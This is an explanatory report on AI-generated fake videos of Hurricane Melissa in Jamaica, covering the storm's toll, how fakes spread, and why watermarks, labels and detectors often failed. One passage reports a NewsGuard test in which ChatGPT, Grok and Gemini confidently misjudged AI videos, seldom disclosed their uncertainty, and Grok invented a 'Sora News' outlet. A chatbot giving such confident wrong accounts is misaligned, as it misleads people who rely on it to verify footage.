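# AI-Generated Fake Videos of Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica, October 2025

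## The storm, the new video tools and earlier hurricane hoaxes

Hurricane Melissa came ashore in south-western Jamaica on 28 October 2025, the strongest hurricane on record to strike the island. As it approached and in the days after it hit, people posted AI-generated videos of the storm on TikTok, X and other platforms. The videos showed invented scenes, such as sharks in a hotel pool and Kingston's airport in ruins, and drew millions of views. News agencies described Melissa as the first big natural disaster since OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September.

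Such clips are one form of misinformation, which is false or misleading content, whether or not the person sharing it means to deceive. Plenty of misinformation about Melissa did not involve AI, and some had no pictures. The Jamaica Observer (2025) reported that on the morning of landfall the island's electricity company, Jamaica Public Service, was still denying a social media rumour that it would shut down the whole national grid that day.

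### A slow storm and its toll

Jamaica had a week's notice of Hurricane Melissa. It became a tropical storm on 21 October, about 510 km south of Port-au-Prince, Haiti, according to The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026), a summary of the US National Hurricane Center's final report. The storm then drifted over very warm water. Jamaican officials briefed the public from 24 October, and that evening the country's Meteorological Service announced a hurricane warning. *Assessment of the Effects and Impacts of Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* (Bello, Hori and colleagues, 2026), the joint damage study by UN agencies and development banks, reports that Melissa reached Category 4 early on 26 October and that the government ordered people out of seven communities in and around Kingston and along the south coast. By dawn on 27 October the storm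 was Category 5, the highest class, and that afternoon it was moving at about 6 km/h, little more than walking pace.

Melissa made landfall near New Hope, in the parish of Westmoreland, shortly after noon local time on 28 October. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025) estimated sustained winds of 185 mph (295 km/h) at landfall, and the final report kept that figure. The final report also raised the estimate of the storm's peak winds, reached over the sea a few hours earlier, to 190 mph, which ties the Atlantic record that Hurricane Allen set in 1980. Accounts based on the first advisories still give 185 mph as the peak.

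Jamaica's official death toll is 45. Ministers announced it at a briefing on 11 November, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Hurricane Melissa death toll in Jamaica rises to 45* (2025), and UN Jamaica's *One year after Hurricane Melissa, needs in western Jamaica remain immense* (2026) gave the same figure a year later. The Watchers reports 95 deaths across the region, including 43 in Haiti. The first press figures were far lower. On 31 October, OPB's *Haiti, Jamaica and Cuba pick up the pieces after Melissa’s destruction* (2025) reported a police count of at least 14 dead in Jamaica, although the Pan American Health Organization's *Situation Report 4 Jamaica* (2025) had listed 19 confirmed deaths a day earlier. These totals exclude 13 people who died later of infections, whom Bello and colleagues list separately. Twelve of them died in an outbreak of leptospirosis, a bacterial disease that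 spreads through floodwater.

Estimates of the cost differ mostly because they measure different things. In November 2025 the World Bank (2025) put the physical damage at US$8.8 billion, or 41% of Jamaica's 2024 GDP, excluding wider economic losses. The later study by Bello and colleagues added lost production, interrupted services and emergency spending, for a total of US$12.23 billion. The head of Jamaica's planning institute rounded that figure in March 2026, in Our Today's *Total loss and damage from Melissa estimated at US $12.2 billion* (2026). *Melissa Dissipates, Leaves Destruction And At Least 50 Dead In Caribbean*, by Morland, Siniawski and colleagues, cites an early estimate of US$48 to 52 billion from the private forecaster AccuWeather, but it covers the whole western Caribbean and so is a poor guide to Jamaica's losses.

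The destruction was also very uneven. In the World Bank's breakdown by parish, which Bello and colleagues reproduce, St Elizabeth in the south-west suffered about US$2.3 billion of physical damage and the parish of Kingston US$14 million. The strongest wind recorded at any station in the capital was 63 mph, compared with 131 mph at New Hope. All the airport damage in their study was at Sangster International in Montego Bay, on the north-west coast, where the storm damaged five gates, some fencing and some equipment. Kingston's airport was not in ruins, although the fake videos showed it that way.

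### Power and phones fail

At 8 a.m. on 28 October, about four hours before landfall, fewer than 10% of customers in Kingston and the neighbouring parishes had lost power, according to the Jamaica Observer. By 4 p.m. more than 530,000 customers across the island, about 77% of the total, were without power. The local government minister, Desmond McKenzie, gave that count in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Over 530,000 Jamaicans without power* (2025). Three days later, officials said 72% of the island was still without electricity, OPB reported.

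The mobile networks held out a little longer. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Flow fixed network widely impacted by Melissa, most mobile customers still connected* (2025) reports that on landfall day Flow, one of the two main operators, had 72% of its mobile customers connected but only 22% of its fibre internet customers online. Some of its mobile sites were running on generators it had put in place before the storm. Mobile service soon got worse. Bello and colleagues estimate that connectivity across the country fell to about 30% of normal immediately after the hurricane, but this figure is rough because the operators had not given the assessors the detailed damage data they asked for. Officials counted 35% of mobile sites in operation on 31 October, according to OPB's report, and an update on the website of PSOJ (2025), a Jamaican business association, put the share at only 37% on 3 November. These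 separate counts are consistent with the estimate and indicate that the blackout lasted well beyond the day of the storm.

Satellite messaging was a partial substitute. The energy minister, Daryl Vaz, signed licences at three in the morning on 28 October that allowed Flow to connect ordinary phones through Starlink satellites, the Jamaica Observer (2025) reported. The service was for text messages, so someone in a flooded town might use it to tell relatives they were alive, but not to send them a video.

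Flow's worst-hit areas included St Elizabeth, the parish with the most damage, so residents who could have filmed the worst of it were among those least able to send footage. Local broadcasters could not make up the shortfall. The storm put about 20% of the country's broadcasting licensees out of operation, and Bello and colleagues note that misinformation and limited access to the affected communities constrained the sector's editorial work.

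Eurovision News Spotlight's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa*, an analysis by fact-checkers at several European public broadcasters, links the spread of fake videos to a shortage of genuine footage when demand was highest. Heavy news coverage before landfall had drawn a large audience and given people who wanted views several days to gather old clips and generate new ones. A day after landfall, the true scale of the damage was still unknown. Some genuine footage appeared, but power cuts made it hard for local people to post, and fake or misrepresented material spread in its place, especially on TikTok. The fact-checkers inferred this from what they saw online and did not count genuine uploads against false ones, but the outage figures fit their explanation well.

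### What a text-to-video model does

A text-to-video model is an AI system that produces a video clip, often with sound, from a written description. Its developers train it on a very large collection of videos paired with descriptions, until it can match words to shapes, textures and kinds of movement. To make a new clip, the model typically starts from random visual noise and removes it in many small steps, each of which brings the picture closer to the description. It works on many frames together, which helps keep an object, such as a palm tree bending in the wind, consistent from one frame to the next. The process doesn't check whether a scene happened, so it can produce a clip of a flooded street in Montego Bay whether or not the street flooded.

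OpenAI's first version of Sora made silent clips. Sora 2 added speech and sound effects that match the picture. OpenAI also built a free phone app around the model, open at first only by invitation. The app has a scrolling feed much like TikTok's, except that every video in it is AI-generated. Eurovision News Spotlight quotes a Vox editor who called the result "infinite servings of AI slop", but also points out that people who watch a clip in the app probably know that it is AI-generated. Viewers are more likely to be misled when someone saves the clip and posts it on TikTok, where it appears alongside real storm footage.

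Google's Veo, a rival to Sora, also generates video with sound from text prompts. It added sound in its third version, released in May 2025. The fact-checkers traced one of the Melissa clips, with almost half a million views, to a Google tool.

### Sharks on the motorway and other old tricks

Fake storm pictures are much older than the new AI video tools. The best known shows a shark swimming along a flooded motorway. Someone cut the shark out of a genuine photograph from the early 2000s and pasted it into a street scene. The picture has circulated during storms since at least 2011, when several news outlets mistook it for a real photograph during Hurricane Irene. It resurfaced in 2023 and caught the attention of US senator Ted Cruz. According to Eurovision News Spotlight, out-of-place sharks have become a meme, and images of them in streets, gardens and swimming pools appear with every large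 flood.

Another old method, which needs no editing skill, is recycled footage, or real video of an earlier or distant event presented as the current one. For part of the day Melissa struck, the top TikTok result for the storm was a compilation of a dozen short clips, most of them familiar from other storms, with more than 1.3 million views. The account that posted it shared only disaster footage. Such accounts are common on TikTok and practice engagement farming, which means posting whatever draws views and followers to earn money or grow an account.

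AI-generated disaster videos also appeared before Sora 2. A tsunami clip made with Sora circulated in February 2025, and after the Texas floods of July 2025, the same fact-checking service documented TikTok disaster pages that used fakes about the floods to attract engagement.

### What the new tools changed

Neither the sharks nor the motive was new in October 2025. The biggest change was that fakes took much less work to make. Whoever made the motorway shark needed suitable photographs of a shark and a road, and the skill to blend them, to produce a single still image. That is presumably one reason people kept reposting the same picture for more than a decade. With a text-to-video app, a person can type a sentence, get a moving scene with sound within minutes at little or no cost, and then ask for another. During Melissa, the fact-checkers found dozens of AI-generated shark videos. People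 had shared many of them before the hurricane reached Jamaica or just as it did, when nobody could yet have filmed the aftermath.

The new clips could also fit the event more closely than recycled footage, which often shows signs of its origin. In the popular TikTok compilation, a US flag was flying in one clip, day alternated with night, and the soundtrack of thunder and screaming was unrelated to the pictures. Someone generating a video can specify Jamaica, and in one Melissa clip the man in the floodwater shouted in a recognisably Jamaican dialect.

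The older methods remained in use alongside AI. Of the videos for which Eurovision News Spotlight gives view counts, the compilation of recycled footage had by far the largest audience. An uploader in October 2025 could still reach a million people without AI, though these few clips are not enough to establish how much of the false material was AI-generated and how much was old footage.

Recycled footage and newly generated clips call for different checks. A reverse image search looks for earlier copies of a picture, so it exposes recycled footage quickly. It finds no copies of a newly generated clip, which a hurried viewer or editor may take as a sign that the footage is fresh. To identify a generated clip, viewers have to look for errors in the picture or rely on some mark of origin. A visible watermark is a logo on the picture that identifies the AI tool that made it. An invisible watermark,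 such as Google's SynthID, is a signal hidden in the picture that software can detect. An AI label is a notice that a platform or uploader attaches to a post containing AI-generated content. Content credentials are signed data, attached to the file, that record how someone made and edited it.

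## What the fake videos showed and how they spread

On Monday 27 October, the day before landfall, the news agency AFP reported finding dozens of AI-generated videos about Hurricane Melissa, most with a Sora watermark. Its journalists found them mainly on TikTok, with a few on Facebook and Instagram, and read the comments to see how viewers had reacted. After they flagged videos to TikTok, the platform appeared to remove more than two dozen, along with several accounts that existed to share them. The AFP report, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, gives neither an exact total nor a search method, so it is better evidence of the kinds of video in circulation than of how common each kind was.

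BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, also reported on 28 October that it had seen dozens of AI-generated videos on TikTok, with millions of views in total. Searching the app for the hurricane's name brought up many clips that were AI-generated or old. Some uploaders had added fake reporters or joined short clips together to make their videos look like local news reports.

### An airport in ruins

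Chan and Sobhan's Associated Press article *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media* (2025) describes a fake clip of Kingston's airport completely wrecked by the storm. Chi'en's report for the New York station Fox 5, *Fake Hurricane Melissa videos flood social media as AI fuels misinformation*, mentions planes floating on runways.

Kingston's airport, Norman Manley International, had been shut for more than two days when Melissa made landfall. Grupo Aeroportuario del Pacífico (2025), the Mexican company that runs both of Jamaica's main airports, told investors that it closed Kingston at 9 p.m. on 25 October and Montego Bay at noon the next day. After the storm, its Kingston subsidiary inspected the runway, terminal buildings and boarding bridges and cleared them for use. Relief flights could land from 4 p.m. on 29 October, little more than a day after landfall, and commercial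 flights were due to resume at 7 the next morning, according to Caribbean National Weekly's *Norman Manley International Airport Reopens for Relief Flights After Hurricane Melissa* (2025). The Jamaica Observer reported that Daryl Vaz, the energy and transport minister, later described the damage at the Kingston airport as minor.

Genuine videos of the damage at Sangster International in Montego Bay spread widely at about the same time. Vaz objected in The Gleaner's *Damage to Sangster International mostly confined to small section* (2025) that these videos, "while alarming", showed only the section with the five damaged gates. Gates 8 to 19, on a separate concourse, had minimal damage. Commercial flights resumed on 1 November. The repairs will cost US$20 million (J$3.2 billion), according to Rose's *$3.2 billion to repair Sangster International* (2026).

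A viewer abroad could therefore have seen, within a day or so, both a fake video of one ruined Jamaican airport and real footage of damage at another. The real footage probably made the fake more believable, especially to people who did not know the two airports are on opposite sides of the island.

### Sharks in the hotel pool

The best-known fakes showed sharks in a hotel swimming pool. Several versions circulated, so news reports about "the shark video" do not all describe the same clip. The one Chan and Sobhan examined had four sharks. BBC Verify saw one with two sharks, in which a nervous speaker regrets leaving a pair of "sliders" (slip-on sandals) in the pool. IBTimes UK's *Hurricane Melissa* quotes a third soundtrack, from a copy posted by the TikTok account romainetv2, in which a woman cries that the whole ocean is on the street and "the pool is gone". People may have generated these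 clips separately or put new voices over the same footage, both of which are easy to do. Either would make it hard to add up the views of any one clip.

The four-shark clip looked realistic at first glance, but Chan and Sobhan noticed that one shark had a strange shape. Misshapen objects are a common error in generated video, and objects can also blend into each other.

They could not establish who made the shark video. One copy on Instagram had a watermark for a TikTok account called Yulian_Studios, whose profile describes its owner, in Spanish, as a creator of content with AI visual effects in the Dominican Republic. The shark video was not on the account's page, though the owner could have made it and later deleted it. The page did have another AI-generated Melissa clip, of an obese man clinging to a palm tree in high winds, which makes the account a plausible source. But the watermark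 on one copy is weak evidence. TikTok adds the uploader's account name to videos downloaded from the app, so the watermark may only identify someone who posted the video.

Other outlets were less cautious. Primetimer's *Is sharks in Jamaica resort pool video real* (2025) says Newsweek named Yulian_Studios as the creator of "one of the most viral shark videos", which may or may not be the pool clip. The same article, citing unnamed reports, says romainetv2 posted the pool video first. Even if that is right, the first known uploader did not necessarily make the video. AP's statement that the maker is unclear fits the published evidence best.

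Sharks appeared in many other settings. BBC Verify described a clip of two fins racing through floodwater towards a beach community. That clip and the two-shark pool clip together had nearly a million views by midday on 28 October. Another clip, in which a woman on a balcony films two sharks in a flooded street, had half a million views on TikTok alone.

### Invented victims and invented parties

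Some of the videos showed people in distress. AFP found one of a woman holding babies in a roofless home and crying for help, and many commenters responded with prayers. Eurovision News Spotlight found commenters on the clip of a man swept away by floodwater asking whether anyone had helped him. That clip was apparently captioned "Hurricane Melissa Grab Rasta" (a Rasta is a follower of Jamaica's Rastafari religion). If so, the uploader probably meant it as a joke, but some viewers thought the man was really drowning.

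Other videos made light of the storm, appearing to show Jamaicans partying, boating, swimming and jet-skiing, often with strong accents that, in AFP's view, seemed meant to reinforce stereotypes. In one, an old man yells at the hurricane that he will not "move for a little breeze". This video also looks like comedy, but one commenter prayed for "grandpa's home and mango tree" and another asked the man to keep posting about the state of his property.

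On the day of landfall, Athena Masson, who teaches meteorology at Jacksonville University in Florida, saw a video on X of a similar scene, with a crowd of Jamaicans swimming in a flooded street. She told the Miami Herald, in *After Hurricane Melissa, a flood of damage*, that she had to watch it a few times before she saw what was wrong. There were too many people in the water, and they swam as if they were at a resort, while people caught in a real flood grab at whatever they can hold.

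Comments show that some viewers believed even the sillier videos, but they are a poor measure of how many did, since people who recognise a fake may scroll past without commenting.

### From the maker to the viewer

Other fakes besides the shark videos were online before the storm reached land. The TikTok post examined in *These clips don't show Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* (Briceño, 2025), a check for the US fact-checking site PolitiFact, went up on 26 October, two days before landfall, with text saying that the hurricane was hitting Jamaica "right now". On the same day, an account posted an AI-generated view of the storm's eye from a plane, the earliest copy that Full Fact found for its check, *Video appearing to show Hurricane Melissa from above is AI*. Genuine footage from those days was less dramatic. On the morning of 28 October, BBC Verify confirmed a video of floodwater running down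 a street in downtown Kingston and another of gusts and rain at a hotel on the north coast.

Accounts devoted to disasters helped spread the fake videos. An account called police.swat28, whose profile picture had the words "Tornado News USA", posted the compilation that was briefly TikTok's top result for Melissa. The video was gone a day later, though it is unclear whether TikTok or the uploader removed it, and the account then posted another compilation. One account that had used fakes of the Texas floods that July promised the "fastest and most accurate climate disaster updates", according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *TikTok disaster accounts use Texas flood fakes to boost engagement*. A bridge collapse in its flood video matched news footage from northern India in 2022. Names and slogans like these make an account look like a news service to people who find it through search.

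Users carried the videos from TikTok to other platforms. A TikTok video about Melissa that included old footage of a roof blowing off a house drew more than 370,000 views when someone reshared it on X. In *AI videos, old storm footage mislabelled as 'Hurricane Melissa' online*, written for the Australian news agency AAP, Elmas (2025) found that Facebook accounts in Australia and New Zealand had posted both AI-generated and recycled clips. One of these accounts shared a Sora clip of a power pole falling into a flooded street with the caption "praying for Jamaica". The caption seems sincere, and the person who wrote it may well have believed the video was real.

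The spread of the fake videos is hardest to trace on WhatsApp, because its groups are private and nobody outside them can count how often a video is forwarded or watched. Jamaica's education and information minister, Dana Morris Dixon, said on 27 October that she was in many WhatsApp groups and that many of the storm videos arriving in them were fake. Most Jamaicans still had electricity and a phone connection that day, so the fakes could reach people who were about to face the storm. The public view counts are large, but they do not show how many of the viewers were in Jamaica.

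### Money and other motives

Henry Ajder, an expert on AI-generated media whom Chan and Sobhan interviewed, said that most of the hurricane fakes he had seen were not political. He suspected that their makers wanted clicks. X pays some users based on engagement with their posts, and YouTube creators can earn a share of advertising money. Ajder estimated that a video with millions of views could earn its creator a few thousand dollars for very little work. An account can also use such videos to gain followers and then promote products or services to them.

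The platforms' payment rules support only part of this. In 2025 X shared revenue with paying subscribers who had at least 500 verified followers and five million impressions over the previous three months, so a single viral post from a new account would earn nothing. TikTok, where most of the Melissa fakes appeared, was stricter, and its main payment scheme required 10,000 followers and covered only original videos longer than a minute. A single Sora clip was much shorter. A compilation could be long enough, but other people's old footage was not original. Most of the TikTok videos therefore probably earned little or nothing directly from TikTok, unless the platform enforced its rules badly. Ajder's point about followers is stronger, since a larger account can qualify for payments later or sell promotion. None of the reports on Melissa documents a payment for a particular clip.

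Some creators were fairly open about using AI. Elmas traced a video of the storm from above to a TikTok account called earthimpacts, which had labelled it as AI-generated. An Instagram account with nearly the same name, evidently belonging to the same creator, appears in *FAKE Video Labeled Eye Of Hurricane Polo Is AI-Generated* (2026), a report on a later storm by the US fact-checking site Lead Stories. The owner wrote in the profile that they were open to partnering with an AI company, and a caption directed viewers to a link for the software used to make the videos. This creator was using fake hurricane footage to promote AI video, so disclosing that it was AI-generated did not hurt the promotion.

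Other uploaders seem to have wanted viewers to stay fooled. According to the Miami Herald, some accounts deleted comments that questioned whether a video was AI-generated. A rule that makers must disclose their use of AI would do little about these uploaders, or about someone who reposts an honest maker's clip as news.

### Old footage did just as well

Recycled footage drew audiences on the same scale as the AI-generated videos. The compilation that Briceño checked had 1.8 million views on TikTok by the afternoon of 27 October, compared with 1.3 million for the one that topped TikTok's search results. Among the AI-generated clips with published view counts, the one of the storm's eye had the most, at 2.6 million, and the one of the balcony sharks had half a million. Journalists recorded these numbers at different times, so the exact ranking is unreliable.

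The compilations used footage of storms from all over the world. Briceño traced the opening shot, of waves breaking over a safety wall, to Maratea in southern Italy in 2018. Other clips came from Oklahoma, Mexico and a 2018 hurricane in Florida. One street scene was from Palermo, and a car in it had a European Union number plate.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, went through another compilation clip by clip. Of its 16 clips, 15 were online before Melissa reached Jamaica, and Full Fact could not date or place the other one. The first clip was a mirror image of footage that a 2020 YouTube video attributed to Hurricane Zeta in Louisiana. Flipping a picture can make it harder for software to match it with earlier copies, though Full Fact did not establish why this clip was flipped. Thompson (2025), in *Video Montage Does NOT Show Clips Of Hurricane Melissa Slamming Kingston,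 Jamaica*, found what appears to be the same montage on a TikTok account called newstoday77, posted the day before landfall. It spread to Facebook, Instagram, Threads and X. The text on the version that Full Fact saw gave a wind speed of 140 mph, while an almost identically worded TikTok caption gave 350 mph, nearly twice the speed of Melissa's strongest winds.

Different uploaders seem to reuse the same clips. Footage of a 2024 storm in Ha Long, Vietnam, appeared in both the montage that Full Fact checked and the Facebook compilation that Elmas examined.

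None of the news agencies or fact-checkers measured what share of the false posts about Melissa was AI-generated. They looked for videos that were striking or that readers had asked about, and wrote up the ones they could debunk. Estimating the share would require checking a random sample of posts about the storm, including false claims made without fake footage. BBC Verify found one such claim, that somebody had engineered the hurricane to clear land for "smart cities", in posts viewed hundreds of thousands of times.

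### The same mixture in 2026

Disasters in the summer of 2026 prompted similar videos. In July, Vargas (2026) reported in *AI's latest problem is deepfake disaster content for farming engagement* on AI-generated and recycled videos of disasters in Venezuela and China, and described them as engagement bait.

On 26 August 2026 floods and mudslides in Nepal killed at least 616 people and left close to 2,000 missing. Misleading videos were online within hours. One showed an elephant pulling a drowning man to safety, and a detection tool confirmed that it was AI-generated. It had been online since 9 August and had already circulated as a scene from monsoon floods in Assam, in north-eastern India. Another video, which supposedly showed the bodies of Assam flood victims, was a staged scene made without AI. An Instagram creator had posted it with a laughing emoji more than two weeks before the flooding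 began. *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* (Borkotoky, 2026), a guide based on the work of several fact-checking teams, concludes that the fabrications about Nepal were not mostly AI-generated. As with Melissa, this judgement is based on the cases that fact-checkers handled rather than a sample of all posts, but it is some evidence against the idea that AI had replaced older methods within a year of Sora 2.

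Fake videos were still spreading from TikTok to other platforms a year later. In November 2026, a Threads account presented a fake video of huge waves at Gordon's Bay, South Africa, as real, although an earlier copy on TikTok had an AI label, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows 'Powerful Waves' Hitting Gordon's Bay, South Africa* (2026).

One fake video from the days before Melissa's landfall was later reused for another storm. On 26 September 2026, a TikTok account posted an AI-generated view from a plane window and described it as the eye of Hurricane Polo, off Mexico's Pacific coast. Lead Stories traced the clip to the Earth Impacts account on Instagram, which had published it eleven months earlier, on 26 October 2025, so it could not show Polo.

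## Watermarks, labels and how they failed

The maker of that clip had disclosed on TikTok and Instagram that it was AI-generated, and most of the videos AFP found had a Sora logo. Many viewers still thought such videos were real. How a mark fails depends largely on where it is. When somebody copies a video to another platform, a mark in the picture usually remains, a mark in the file is often lost, and a mark on the post is not copied.

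### Marks in the picture

OpenAI wrote in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), published the day Sora 2 came out, that every video would have a visible watermark at launch. Its *Sora 2 system card*, a safety document, specifies a moving watermark for downloaded videos. A logo that moves around the frame is harder to remove than a fixed one, as Eurovision News Spotlight points out.

Subscribers to the $200-a-month "Pro" plan could download Sora videos without the logo, according to *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the forum LessWrong. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* claimed visible watermarks only for "many outputs".

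SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, is a signal in the pixels of a picture or video and in the frequencies of a soundtrack (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). According to Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the signal usually survives resizing, recolouring and compression, though enough changes can make it undetectable.

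OpenAI could also use internal image and audio search tools to trace videos back to Sora, but viewers and newsrooms had no access to those tools.

### Marks on the file and the post

An AI tool or a camera writes content credentials into the file when it makes a picture or video, and the company behind the tool signs them cryptographically. If somebody later changes the file without properly updating the credentials, checking software reports an error. Camera makers and news organisations use the same standard, called C2PA, for genuine pictures, so a file with credentials is not necessarily AI-generated, and someone has to read them to find out.

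The record can hold much more information than a watermark, but it is easy to lose. OpenAI concedes in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that uploading a file, resizing it, converting it to another format or taking a screenshot can strip or break the record. OpenAI maintained that all Sora videos had content credentials. The LessWrong author tested downloaded Sora 2 videos, found no credentials and called the claim false.

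A platform can add an AI label automatically if it finds credentials or another mark in the file. The label belongs to the post, so when someone downloads the video and posts it again, the new post has no label unless they add one or the platform detects a mark.

Community notes on X have the same weakness and are also slow. A user must write a note, and X shows it publicly only after enough other users rate it helpful. By then, most of the people who will see a post about a hurricane may already have seen it.

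### Viewers who believed marked videos

The commenter who prayed for "grandpa's home" was watching a video with a Sora logo, according to The Standard. The video of the man swept away by floodwater had the logo and an "AI" hashtag, but people still asked whether anyone had helped him. The Facebook account that posted the video of the falling power pole with the words "praying for Jamaica" also shared a second Sora video, of roofs flying off buildings. Elmas found the logo clearly visible on both videos.

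One likely reason is that the logo does not include the word "AI". The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) describes it as the name of a product, "Sora". When Melissa struck, the app was four weeks old and open only by invitation. A viewer who had never heard of it could easily mistake "Sora" for the name of the person who filmed the video.

People who know that a video is AI-generated can also forget it. Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, studied 254 comments on 41 videos inside the Sora app, where everything is AI-generated. Some commenters wrote that they had forgotten this for a moment. One had been wondering what the people in the house would think. The sample is small and the researchers chose videos with at least ten comments, so the study does not show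 how common such lapses are. But if viewers can forget inside the app, a small moving logo on TikTok is unlikely to be enough to remind them.

### When the logo is gone

The Miami Herald reported that some of the Melissa videos had their watermarks cropped or blurred. The Decoder's article *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reported that removing the Sora logo took no technical skill and no money. The article covered a test by NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites. Many other video generators add no logo, or one that is easy to crop out, so the absence of a logo is not evidence that a video is real.

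NewsGuard showed Sora videos of invented events to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to test how well a chatbot could help a viewer in doubt. Without the watermark, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of them as AI-generated, even though OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and Sora. With the watermark, ChatGPT failed in 7.5% of cases, Grok in 30% and Gemini in none. The gap suggests that ChatGPT was mostly relying on the watermark. Grok misinterpreted the watermark on one video about fighter jets and attributed the video to "Sora News", a non-existent news organisation, The Decoder reports.

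The chatbots rarely disclosed that they could not tell whether a video was AI-generated. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. A confident wrong answer can be worse than none because it gives the person who asked a reason to share the video.

Specialised detectors also rely on watermarks. *RobustSora* (Wang, Liu and Sun, 2025) tested ten detection models on 6,500 videos, some real and some from five generators, including Sora 2. It compared their accuracy on AI-generated videos with and without their watermarks, and on real videos with and without fake ones. Changing the watermarks lowered accuracy by up to 9.4 percentage points, and the effect was statistically significant for seven of the ten models in each test. The drop was 11 to 14 points for Sora 2, against 3 to 6 for the generators Pika and Open-Sora 2. In a control test, the editing itself changed accuracy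 by no more than 2 points, so most of the loss came from the missing watermark.

A detector can still be useful after a drop of that size, but published accuracy figures may be too high for the videos that most need checking. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for detectors from thirteen companies. It found detectors from six and fooled all but one.

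### The eye of the storm

The clip of Melissa's eye shows that disclosure can get lost even when nobody removes a watermark. In the caption of the earliest copy that Full Fact found, on TikTok, the maker called it "a simulation made with ai" and wrote that it was not real. The account's profile described its subject as "AI disaster curiosity". On Instagram, the maker added "Ai generated" and the hashtag "madewithai", but also the hashtag "realstorm", which probably made the disclosure less clear.

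Copies then spread on Facebook, X and Instagram as real footage. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), whose research planes fly into hurricanes, confirmed that the video was fake, according to The Independent's *Watch out*. The maker had followed disclosure rules, but the disclosure was in the caption and the profile, and reposters copied only the video.

A viewer who knew how tall hurricanes are could have recognized the clip as fake without a label, but most people scrolling through TikTok don't know this. The clip shows the hurricane from far above, through what looks like an airliner's window. Hurricanes can reach 55,000 feet, and commercial jets fly no higher than about 43,000, so no passenger could have had that view. Athena Masson, the meteorology teacher who noticed what was wrong with the video of the swimming crowd, had her aviation students work this out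 in class.

When the clip reappeared in September 2026 as supposed footage of Hurricane Polo, its new Spanish caption named the storm and did not mention AI. But Lead Stories found an AI label on the video on TikTok, and Hive's detector rated it 99.9% likely to be AI-generated. That figure is the software's confidence in one result and does not measure how often the detector is right. NOAA had published a video from inside Polo's eye three days before the fake went up, so a shortage of real footage, which may help explain the fakes from Jamaica, does not explain this one.

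### The hospital at Black River

The fake video that the European fact-checkers traced to a Google tool had almost half a million views and no AI label. They identified it with the SynthID Detector, which finds a watermark that viewers cannot see. Google had opened the detector only to early testers, so ordinary viewers could not check for the watermark.

Google's SynthID watermark also exposed a still picture that supposedly showed Black River Hospital, in St Elizabeth, with its roof torn away. The picture drew tens of thousands of shares and likes on X before a community note warned that it was AI-generated. The New Zealand Herald used it in a news story but later removed it. When Full Fact ran the picture through Google's reverse image search, the result labelled it "made with Google AI", and a Google spokesperson confirmed that it carried the watermark. Anyone could therefore get some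 information about a still picture by searching for it.

Melissa did damage the hospital. Anyone who checked the news would have found reports of the damage, which made the false picture more believable. A careless correction could easily have given the impression that the hospital was fine.

The watermark alone did not prove that the hospital picture was fake, because a real photograph touched up with a Google tool could have the same mark. Google had told Full Fact, about an earlier picture of the Los Angeles fires, that SynthID shows that somebody used AI to generate or modify an image, but not how or to what degree. Full Fact therefore compared the hospital picture with satellite images and found that the real hospital's layout and surroundings were different. The earliest copy it could find came from an account with the description "Real disasters. AI visuals".

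A positive watermark check on a video shows that somebody used Google's AI for all or part of the file, but not that the whole scene came from Veo, Google's video generator. Google gives the example of a check that finds the watermark in ten seconds of audio and nowhere in the pictures. Such a file could be real footage with an AI-generated soundtrack.

A negative result proves even less. Google's help page states that if the check finds no watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the file, but it also says that the watermark can become undetectable after many alterations. The Detector's own guidance, which Rijo quotes, says that a file without a detected watermark may still be AI-generated and that false alarms are possible but very rare. In a test by Google DeepMind researchers, one version of the image watermark was detectable 99.72% of the time after severe alterations, with false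 alarms in 0.1% of cases. These figures come from SynthID's maker and apply to images, not video.

### What the platforms required and what they did

TikTok already required users to disclose realistic AI-generated content, and Meta required labels on photorealistic AI-generated videos on Facebook and Instagram. AFP found labels on only some of the TikTok clips. TikTok apparently removed videos after AFP flagged them, which suggests that it could act on reports, but it had not taken those videos down on its own.

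Tests with known AI-generated material show that labelling failures went well beyond Melissa. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. The Washington Post put an AI-generated video on eight platforms, according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database. None kept the video's content credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers must click through to see.

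In 2025, AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms, examined what people find when they search. About half of the TikTok posts with AI-generated imagery had a label, compared with 23% of only 13 such posts on Instagram. The count includes labels that uploaders added themselves, which may be why TikTok did better than in tests of automatic labelling.

Indicator repeated its test in early 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the most, at 67%. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Labelling fails partly because companies mark their output differently. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* that Meta's AI tool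 records its use in a field that Instagram recognised in some images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed.

LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the OpenAI material. That counts against the LessWrong finding, at least for files made in 2026, since the platforms must have had something to recognise. TikTok, where most of the Melissa fakes appeared, was not among the three. The tests were also fairly easy, because the testers had no reason to hide where their files came from, while a storm video may be downloaded and edited several times before it reaches its largest audience.

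User corrections have not made up for the failures of watermarks and labels. In September 2026 Indicator reported that crowdsourced fact-checking on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

### What has changed since Melissa

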